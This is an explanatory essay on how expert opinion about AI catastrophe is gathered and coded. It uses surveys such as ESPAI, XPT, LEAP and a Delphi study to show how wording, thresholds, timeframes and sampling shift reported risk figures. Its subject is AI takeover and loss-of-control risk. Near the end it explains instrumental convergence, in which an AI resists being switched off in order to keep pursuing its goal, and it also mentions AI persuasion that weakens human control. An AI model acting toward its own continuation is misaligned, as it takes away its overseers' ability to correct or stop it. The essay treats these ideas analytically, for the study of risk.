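# How to compile and code expert opinion on AI catastrophe, and where it goes wrong

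## What a compilation of expert opinion claims to show

People debating whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, often cite expert opinion. They usually rely on a compilation, which is a collection of expert views drawn from existing statements, estimates, signatures or surveys. Compilations range from web pages of quotations to surveys of thousands of researchers.

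The most familiar figure of this kind comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), one round of a survey (ESPAI) that the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that a recent survey had shown that "half of AI researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. A month earlier, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology had used the same survey in the New York Times. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, wrote of "half of those surveyed" and of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Both essays link to the survey, but they differ in who holds the belief and what the belief is about.

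For Tegmark's version to be true, five things have to hold.

1. The respondents had the same event in mind. "Extinction" is fairly clear and "severe disempowerment" is not, and a 10% chance by 2050 is a very different belief from a 10% chance at any time ever.
2. The organisers asked the right people, meaning a fair sample of AI researchers and not one corner of the field.
3. Those people answered, or at least the ones who stayed silent think much as the others do.
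4. Whoever processed the answers read them as the respondents meant them. That is easy with a number in a box and much harder with a sentence from an interview.
5. Whoever combined the answers did the sums properly, and whoever repeated the result kept its wording.

If even one condition fails, the claim is unsupported, and readers can't tell this from the words "half" and "10%". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and persistent critic of the survey, challenged the first three conditions in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Weiss-Blatt objects that the question was vague and had no time limit, that the invitations went to people from only two conferences, and that few of those people answered the items on extinction, and concludes that the claim is false. These objections show only that it is unproven, since the researchers who weren't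 invited or didn't answer might agree with those who did.

### Five kinds of source

The simplest source is a list of quotations, with one remark per person. The list on the Improve the News website includes both Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who died in 1964, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's neural networks, who in June 2023 dismissed the idea of AI threatening humanity as "preposterously ridiculous". Such a list can be good evidence of what each person said. But somebody chose the people and trimmed the remarks, and most of the remarks include no numerical estimate.

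A P(doom) table lists people's stated probabilities that AI leads to a catastrophic outcome, often without defining the outcome or giving a date. The term P(doom) began as shorthand on internet forums and reached the newspapers in 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the two ends of the range: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99%, and LeCun at effectively zero. Putting both figures in one column implies that the two men answered the same question, but usually nobody has checked that they did.

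A signed statement shows that many people assented to one text, but it is hard to infer a probability from their signatures. The *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, released by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in May 2023, is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It had more than 350 signatories at its release, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter urging AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to TIME. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% can sign the one-sentence statement in good conscience, while someone who puts it at 50% may refuse to sign the pause letter because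 they think a pause would backfire. It is also unknown how many people read either text and declined to sign.

Surveys fix that last defect. The organisers pick people from a list, called the sampling frame, ask them all the same questions, and count the answers. ESPAI is the standard example. Because the organisers know how many people they invited, a reader can work out what share replied and what share of those gave a certain answer, which isn't possible with a list of quotations.

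Structured elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for drawing judgements from experts and combining them. It generally involves fewer people than a survey and asks more of each. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, with feedback in between. In Cooke's classical model, the organisers weight experts by their performance on test questions. In adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the inquiry together. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed how researchers put numbers on threats to humanity and argued for much wider use of Delphi and related methods. They also complained that people in the field keep citing figures from badly run exercises when sounder estimates exist.

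### The basic concepts, in small numbers

Beard and colleagues distinguish frequentist probability from subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief. A frequentist probability can be checked by counting, as when a fair die shows a six in about one roll out of six. Human extinction has no such frequency, so when a researcher says "10%", the number is a subjective probability. It means roughly that the researcher would find the event about as surprising as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked for people's "current best guesses". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a blunter description of such numbers, "gut feeling". That may fit some estimates in practice, but it is a little unfair to the concept. As Beard and colleagues explain it, a person who states a subjective probability should give reasons that others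 can challenge, and should revise the number as evidence comes in.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds human-level AI, a 20% chance of catastrophe if somebody does, and no chance of an AI catastrophe otherwise. Her overall probability is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10%.

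Ana says 20% if an interviewer asks "How likely is catastrophe, given human-level AI?" and 10% if the interviewer leaves out the condition. A table with both answers would show a doubling even though she has not changed her mind. Some ESPAI questions include such a condition, telling respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every researcher takes this as a given.

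The same arithmetic applies to longer chains. If a catastrophe needs three steps, with probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%, each conditional on the steps before it, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, which is again 10%. When someone writes out the steps, critics can dispute each one instead of only the total.

The median of a group's answers is the middle one when they are lined up from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Five people who answer 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10% have a median of 10% and a mean of 6%. Another five, who answer 9, 9, 10, 90 and 90%, also have a median of 10%, but their mean is 41.6%. In both groups, at least half the members see a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe. That familiar claim is therefore about the median, and nobody can tell from it alone whether a group is made up of mildly worried and untroubled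 people, or of people close to despair and people who are merely uneasy.

The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers, 200 reply, and 100 of those see a risk of 10% or more. The response rate is 20%, and the organiser can correctly report that half of respondents hold this view. Among all 1,000, though, the true share could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 800 who did not reply hold the view, to 90%, if all of them do. Both extremes are far-fetched, but narrowing the range requires some knowledge of the people who did not reply, not just more respondents of the same sort. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who reply hold different views from those who do not.

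Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty different events and about ten of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration is also a property of many forecasts taken together, since a single forecast of 10% is compatible with either outcome. Human extinction can happen at most once, and no one would be alive afterwards to score the forecast.

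Forecasting tournaments get round this by asking many questions that resolve soon, such as "Will this government fall before June?". Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers have selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments of this kind, so they have a scored record that most AI researchers lack. AI researchers have spent years working with AI systems, which most superforecasters have not. It is much less clear than partisans of either group tend to suggest whether the record or the experience counts for more when the question is about an unprecedented catastrophe decades away.

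### Describing opinion and estimating risk

Compilers and their readers tend to confuse three questions: what experts believe, how many of them share a belief, and whether the belief is accurate. Quotation lists and p(doom) tables are evidence of what certain named people believe. A good survey also shows how common the belief is. Even careful compiling cannot settle whether the belief is accurate.

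In the best case, an organiser asks every living AI researcher one precise question about extinction before 2100, and all of them answer honestly. All five conditions then hold. If half of the researchers say 10% or more, it is true that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction by that date. They could still be badly wrong in either direction, because their answers only show what they believe.

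The comparisons that made the claim famous hide this step because they come from fields where there is good reason to trust an expert's probability. Tegmark asks the reader to imagine that half of all astronomers give an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Harari and colleagues ask who would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from measurements, using a method that has correctly predicted many earlier passes, and aircraft engineers have test rigs and a long record of crashes. A reader who accepts either comparison extends the same trust to AI experts, though nobody in AI has yet earned it in the same way.

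Dietterich comes close to saying that these opinions are worthless. He told Scientific American that he doubts whether most respondents carry out "a careful risk analysis" before they answer, and he would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit carefully. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The two positions can be reconciled, because Grace is defending a description of what a profession thinks, and Dietterich is saying that such a description is a poor substitute for an estimate of the risk. Widespread worry among the people who build a technology is some evidence that there is something to worry about, and a good reason to fund the analysis Dietterich wants, but it can't be used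 to establish whether 10% is the right number.

The same limit applies to reassuring results. If a flawless survey found that nine in ten researchers put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0%, it would show what researchers believe, but they could still be wrong.

### Who relies on the figures

These numbers matter to more than methodologists because people act on them. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of its 2022 survey, half of them in the New York Times. Campaigners such as Tristan Harris, one of Harari's co-authors, cited the figure on television and in a widely shared video. Weiss-Blatt called on the New York Times and TIME to print corrections. Sceptics can cite surveys too. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on a survey that a team at University College London sent to more than 4,000 researchers, and answers no to the title's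 question.

Expert estimates of the risk from AI reached the United States Congress in September 2026. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic had put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set that estimate beside others from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in effect a small p(doom) table. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) attributes the growing number of lawmakers calling for rules to the warnings of two Anthropic researchers, who are a very small sample, however well placed.

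Such claims also appear in court. SecurityWeek reported that AI's dangers came up in the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI despite a warning from the judge. That November, four organisations sued the leading AI companies in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse the companies of assigning "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, up to the death of every human being. In support, they cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They add that, according to Amodei, this threat includes a large-scale biological attack. Most of humanity could survive such an attack, so the 25% would cover more than extinction.

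## Defining the catastrophe before asking about it

To turn a phrase like Amodei's "really, really badly" into an answerable question, someone has to write an operationalization, which specifies what exactly must happen, how bad it must be, what must cause it, by when, and under what conditions. It also helps to settle in advance who will judge whether the event has happened. These choices can greatly change the estimate. In May and June 2026, one panel of experts gave a 62% chance to one sort of AI disaster by 2050, and a chance of between 1% and 5%, depending on the speed of AI progress, to another. The two estimates are consistent because the first disaster requires 50 deaths and the second about 800 million.

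The table below gives the wording used in four studies. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI), AI Impacts asked everybody the "extremely bad" question, and then gave each respondent one of three further wordings at random. The XPT is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, and Rose Hadshar wrote an account of its AI questions with the institute. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of LEAP, a repeated survey by the same institute. The last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts. "HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

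| Study | Outcome and threshold | Cause | Time limit | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | HLMI | None ("in the long run") | HLMI exists at some point | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "Future AI advances" | None | None | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Same | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | None | 10% |
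| ESPAI 2023 | Same | "Future AI advances" | 100 years | None | 5% |
| XPT 2022 | Over 10% of humans die within five years | AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | AI experts, by 2100: 12% |
| XPT 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 humans left | AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | AI experts, by 2100: 3% |
| LEAP Wave 9 | Deaths, within five years, of over 10% of those alive at the outset | AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Experts, by 2100: 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
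| LEAP Wave 9 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | An AI-driven event | End of 2050 | None stated | Experts: 62% |
| Delphi 2026 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Each of 24 AI risks separately | Late 2030 | Business as usual | 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" |

The results are medians, except for the Delphi figure, which is a mean.

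### The outcome and its threshold

The XPT's organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, so a few scattered bands of survivors would still count as extinction. Their other threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is much easier to reach, and the AI experts gave it a 12% probability, compared with 3% for extinction. A journalist who calls the 12% a risk of extinction overstates the experts' estimate fourfold.

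AI Impacts widened the outcome instead. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Grace explains that the organisers cared about any scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive. As a result, nobody can separate extinction from disempowerment in the answers. A respondent who puts extinction at 4% and disempowerment at 1% gives the same answer, 5%, as one who puts extinction at 1% and disempowerment at 4%. Grace concedes this, and sees some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind, since several of them wrote comments about other dangers. The "extremely bad" question is even less precise, because it gives extinction only as an example and each respondent decides what else is equally bad.

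People also disagree about what "doom" means. In a small poll on an online forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), the organiser laid out a scale of futures that could follow artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The scale ran from mass suffering, through AI taking control without bloodshed while human welfare rose quickly, to everybody gaining but inequality growing. Voters picked the mildest future that they would still call doom, and about 80% of the 21 voters did not count disempowerment as doom. One participant gave a 15% chance to mass loss of life and a 60% chance to disempowerment without it, so that person's p(doom) is either 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts. The poll is too small to show how common each definition is, but p(doom) figures can't be compared if people use even two different definitions.

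Saeri and colleagues wanted one scale for harms as unlike as cyberattacks and inequality, so they let any of several thresholds count as catastrophic. These included a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which are very different amounts of harm. LEAP's experts see a one-in-four chance that the cybercrime losses people report to the FBI will reach $93 billion by 2031 if AI progress is rapid. A Delphi panelist thinking of fraud could therefore get close to the top of the scale without imagining any deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that experts may have fixed on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that "authoritarian lock-in" may belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also seems to have no category for a loss of $50 billion, because in the paper's summary "severe" financial harm ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" harm begins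 above $100 billion.

Defining the outcome more broadly can also shrink a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes two groups, one concerned about AI and one sceptical, whose forecasts of existential catastrophe were roughly 20 percentage points apart. For a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major population decline and very low well-being, their median forecasts were 40% and 30%. The organisers changed both the outcome and the time horizon, so it is hard to tell which brought the groups closer.

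### The cause

ESPAI's "inability to control" wording excludes catastrophes caused by a dictator or terrorist whose AI obeys perfectly, while the "future AI advances" wording includes them. Every case of the narrower event is also a case of the wider one, so the narrower event cannot be more probable. The median answer was nonetheless 10% for the narrower wording and 5% for the wider one.

No individual was inconsistent, since different people answered each version, but AI Impacts had assigned them at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the wider wording and 51% did on the narrower one. This explains most of the puzzle, because when a group is split so evenly, a few people in every hundred are enough to move the median from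 5% to 10%. The means, 16.2% for the wider wording and 19.4% for the narrower, are also in the wrong order, but they are much closer together than "twice as likely" suggests.

The claim about "half of AI researchers" depends on the question's wording. In the 2022 survey, only the "inability to control" question, which 162 people answered, had a median of 10%. On the "extremely bad" question, nearly half of respondents (48%) gave a probability of 10% or more. The most plainly worded of the three questions, about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, had a median of 5%.

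Cases are harder to classify when AI is one of several causes. Suppose a group releases an engineered virus after using a chatbot for three of the forty steps in making it. LEAP's organisers asked separately about catastrophes that AI directly causes and catastrophes from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put these at 10% and 15% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated each person's ratio of AI-caused risk to total risk. The median was about two-thirds in the rapid-progress scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. The forecasters' written reasons show that part of the disagreement is over which catastrophes to attribute to AI, so two people who expect the same future could give different answers. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the non-AI dangers as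 large and separate.

Overlapping causes also make it wrong to add up the Delphi figures. Saeri and colleagues have one category for weapons and cyberattacks and another for dangerous capabilities, and they accept that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would add up to at least 180%.

### The time limit

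Two of ESPAI's wordings differ only in the phrase "within the next 100 years". Both have a median of 5%, but the mean is 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it. Grace points out that anyone who sees at least a 5% chance within a century must also see at least a 5% chance ever. The reverse doesn't follow, so a compiler who merges the two groups can only report the result as a minimum for "ever".

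LEAP's organisers avoid this by asking for several dates. At its launch in 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The organisers also put the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In its slow scenario, AI by 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the expert medians for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

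| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives a roughly fivefold increase from slow to rapid progress. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Often a compiler has a forecast for 2100 and wants to compare it with one that covers only five years. The usual method is to assume a constant hazard, meaning the same small chance of catastrophe in every year that the world has reached safely. From 2026 to 2100 is about 75 years, so for the 10% figure the annual chance *h* has to satisfy

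(1 − *h*)^75 = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

This makes *h* about 0.14%. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.90^(5/75), or about 0.7%. Dividing 10% by fifteen gives nearly the same answer, but that shortcut works only for small probabilities. If the chance is 62% over 25 years, dividing by five gives 12.4% for a five-year period, whereas a constant hazard gives 17.6%.

The constant hazard is an assumption that LEAP's experts don't seem to share. At 0.14% a year, the risk by 2050 would be about 3.4%, but they said 5%. Their rapid-progress medians imply a hazard of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that, as if the danger were greatest while the technology is new. Their slow-progress medians imply a hazard that rises from about 0.02% a year to 0.05%, then falls back to 0.02%. These figures are rough because the median expert for 2030 may not be the median expert for 2100. Someone who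 expects the danger to arrive only with much stronger AI might put almost all of the 10% after 2050, which would make 0.7% over the next five years far too high.

### The conditions

Every number in the table of LEAP medians is conditional. "If AI rivals the best humans at everything by 2030, there is a 10% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity by 2100" is a claim that someone who thinks rapid progress very unlikely can accept without much alarm. Without the "if", it becomes a much stronger claim that the panel never made. To get an overall probability, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. If an expert gives the rapid world a probability *r*, gives the slow world the rest, and ignores everything in between, the overall risk by 2100 is

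10% × *r* + 2% × (1 − *r*).

With *r* at 25% this comes to 4%.

LEAP's earlier figure of 23% for rapid progress is a predicted share of votes, so it should not be used for *r*. The organisers asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match to reality. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario anyway, should answer 23%. The institute's own report at first described the figure as a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the report confused the chance of rapid progress, the way the panel would vote, and the predicted share of votes. The institute has since corrected its wording.

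A conditional forecast also doesn't show what a policy would achieve. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 in the slow-progress scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The scenarios describe 2030, but a world headed for rapid progress would probably already look different in 2026. Likewise, the fivefold difference in catastrophic risk may partly reflect other things that tend to accompany rapid progress, which slowing AI down would not necessarily remove. The institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk.

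ESPAI's "extremely bad" question also has a condition, the one Dietterich disliked. Over an unlimited future, the condition changes little for a respondent who is sure that HLMI will come eventually, but with a deadline it changes a lot. The survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who accepts that forecast, and sees a 5% chance of disaster whenever HLMI arrives, can put the chance of an HLMI disaster by 2047 at no more than 2.5%. But respondents may not have had a stable idea of HLMI. Their combined forecast for when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same as every task, was 2116.

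Organisers can also accidentally leave out part of a question when they change a condition. After the XPT, its organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100. Hadshar reports that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their estimate of AI extinction risk under this assumption, from 0.225% to 1%. But the follow-up question did not mention AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% in the main tournament, so this omission could explain the entire increase.

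Adding even one word to a question makes its results harder to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that reused ESPAI's plainest wording but added "unimpeded" in brackets and offered answer ranges instead of a blank box. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, more than two years after ESPAI, which probably explains more of the gap than the added word does. The paper lists all these influences, but the survey can't separate them.

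### Who decides whether it happened

A forecast can be checked only if someone has specified how to determine the outcome. LEAP's organisers often use an existing measure. For democratic decline they use the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects little change by 2040 overall but, under rapid AI progress, sees a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least five will. For cybercrime they use the FBI's annual figures for losses, which were nearly $21 billion for 2025. The experts' median forecasts for 2031 are $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Existing measures have gaps, though, and the FBI's figures leave out losses that people don't report.

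An event two days after Wave 9 closed showed how much the exact criterion matters. The experts had given a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, with 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On June 12, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models and the question covered only initial releases. A forecaster who had expected government action that summer would have been broadly right but scored as wrong. Keeping the criterion fixed is still justified, because organisers who could relax it after the event could make any forecaster look good.

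The catastrophic outcomes people fear most tend to be the hardest to judge. Deaths can be counted, at least in principle, but the definition still needs care. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so between 3% and 4% of those alive at the start of a five-year period die before its end anyway, and the question should make clear whether they count towards the 10%. Permanent disempowerment is much harder to judge, because nobody could certify that it was permanent until long afterwards, if at all. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which captures what many people worry about. In a later project, the institute's staff at first wanted a definition close to Ord's, but after interviews with experts they struggled to find satisfactory criteria for it.

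### Comparing two panels

LEAP's question about a smaller disaster, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, got 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. The forecasters most often expected AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, and after those military systems. Assuming that such an event does happen by 2050, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and even odds that it comes by 2035. The chance by 2031 is therefore about

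0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or roughly 15%.

This is only an approximation, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. For example, three experts might put the event at 90%, 62% and 20%, and its early arrival at 10%, 25% and 60%. The medians are 62% and 25%, as in LEAP, and their product is 15.5%. But the experts' own products are 9%, 15.5% and 12%, with a median of 12%.

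The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm by late 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. It looks like a similar number for a similar period, but the two differ in at least six ways:

- LEAP's event needs 50 deaths and the Delphi study's more than a million. The financial threshold is the same, and the Delphi study also counts intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.
- LEAP's figure covers AI-driven events of every kind, and the 21.5% covers one risk out of 24.
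- The Delphi panelists had to assume that nobody would take new measures against AI risks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective measures, their figure fell to about 12%.
- LEAP's estimate runs to 2031 and the Delphi estimate to late 2030.
- LEAP reports medians. The Delphi figure is a mean, which a minority of very high answers can pull up.
- The Delphi panelists rated only those risks in which they had expertise, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists.

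Any event that kills a million people also kills 50, so judging by deaths and causes alone, LEAP's figure should be higher than the other survey's 21.5%, but it is 15%. Intangible harm, the business-as-usual assumption, the use of a mean or a more worried panel could each explain the gap, and the published figures don't show which does. Listing both percentages in one column would hide these differences.

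The contrast is even greater with forecasts about the death of a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasters gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of between 0.01% and 0.35%. They point to the tournament's higher threshold, since a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people and Saeri and colleagues' own category of catastrophic harm starts at one million deaths.

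### Trying the questions out first

A question can specify a threshold, a cause, a date and a judge and still confuse the experts answering it. The Delphi study had an item on the welfare of AI systems, but its scale of harms covered only harm to humans. Experts were told to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it "where appropriate". Their comments showed that they found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts. A few trial interviews would probably have exposed the problem before the question went to the panel.

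AI Impacts holds interviews of this kind for ESPAI. Grace describes asking test respondents to take the survey while talking aloud about what they think each question means and how they arrive at an answer. If someone reads "severe disempowerment" and starts reasoning about job losses, the organiser knows that the wording has failed, even though the person's numerical answer would have looked normal. AI Impacts tested the questions that were new in 2023 in several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. The interviews find misunderstandings that come up in conversation, but they didn't remove the doubt about what respondents count as "extremely bad". The organisers also have a reason not to reword old questions, because they can track opinion from one survey to the next only if the wording stays the same.

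Trial runs can also show that a questionnaire asks for too much detail or too little. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) wanted experts to estimate the risk that AI systems persuade people to make decisions that weaken human control over AI. Their first design asked for an estimate of every variable in their risk model, and participants found it slow and hard to reason in that much detail. The second asked for a single judgement of each scenario as a whole. Participants had to keep too many factors in mind at once, and the researchers couldn't tell afterwards which factor had driven the answers. The third asked a few separate questions about each scenario, and nobody complained that it was too detailed or not detailed enough. Levy and colleagues consider the right level of detail an open question and suspect that it depends on the risk.

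## Deciding whose opinions to gather and checking who answered

The choice of who answers a question can change the result as much as the wording does. Participants in the XPT all forecast the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. According to the summary by Grace and colleagues, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. A compiler could raise the reported estimate twelvefold by picking a different group. Some of the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval for the 15 experts on existential risk in general runs from 1.9% to 14%, so the order of the three expert groups may be due to chance. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters is harder to explain that way.

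### Who counts as an expert

Authors at leading AI conferences are the easiest group to list, because the conferences publish their names and survey organisers don't have to judge anyone's expertise. These authors know how AI systems work, but few specialise in catastrophe. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

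Safety specialists have read and thought far more about whether AI is dangerous than most people have. But many of them chose the field because they were already worried, and people who conclude that AI isn't dangerous tend to take up other work. A survey of specialists is therefore likely to overrepresent the view that AI is dangerous.

AI researchers in general may be self-selected in the other direction, since people who think AI is dangerous are less likely to spend a career building it. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares raise this possibility in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Staff at AI companies see systems that outsiders don't, but their salaries depend on those systems, which could tempt them to play down the danger or exaggerate their product's power. Scholars of nuclear war or pandemics know how large disasters unfold but may know little about neural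 networks. Superforecasters' predictions have been scored for accuracy, but on other questions.

No group is neutral, so the right choice of whom to ask depends on the claim. To support a claim like "half of AI researchers believe X", the organisers need to survey AI researchers, whether or not those researchers know much about catastrophe. It is much less obvious whom to ask for an estimate of the risk itself, and it seems sensible to ask several groups and report their answers separately, as LEAP's organisers do with experts, superforecasters and the public.

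### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

One reason to prefer specialists is that most AI researchers have read little of the literature on AI catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses, about 10%. Field asked how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same few subgoals, such as self-preservation, because these are useful for almost any goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't fetch the coffee afterward. The idea is central to many arguments for AI catastrophe because it gives a reason to expect conflict with humans even if nobody gives the machine a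 hostile goal.

The paper's abstract states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who said they knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more. A compiler who copies the abstract makes the experts look less familiar with the concept than they said they were.

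Experts who knew the term were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

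Two explanations would both predict a correlation between knowing the arguments about AI danger and worrying about it. Field suggests that sceptics may doubt the danger because they haven't met the arguments, in which case many of them would worry more if they read them. But the worry could also come first, because people who already suspect that AI is dangerous are more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary than people who find the subject silly.

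The choice of participants may also have produced part of it. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey, and they would naturally know the terms and be worried. There were probably only eight of them. The published shares are 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others, which don't fit all 111 respondents but fit 86 exactly (57, 14, 8 and 7). The other 25 presumably never answered the question about their work.

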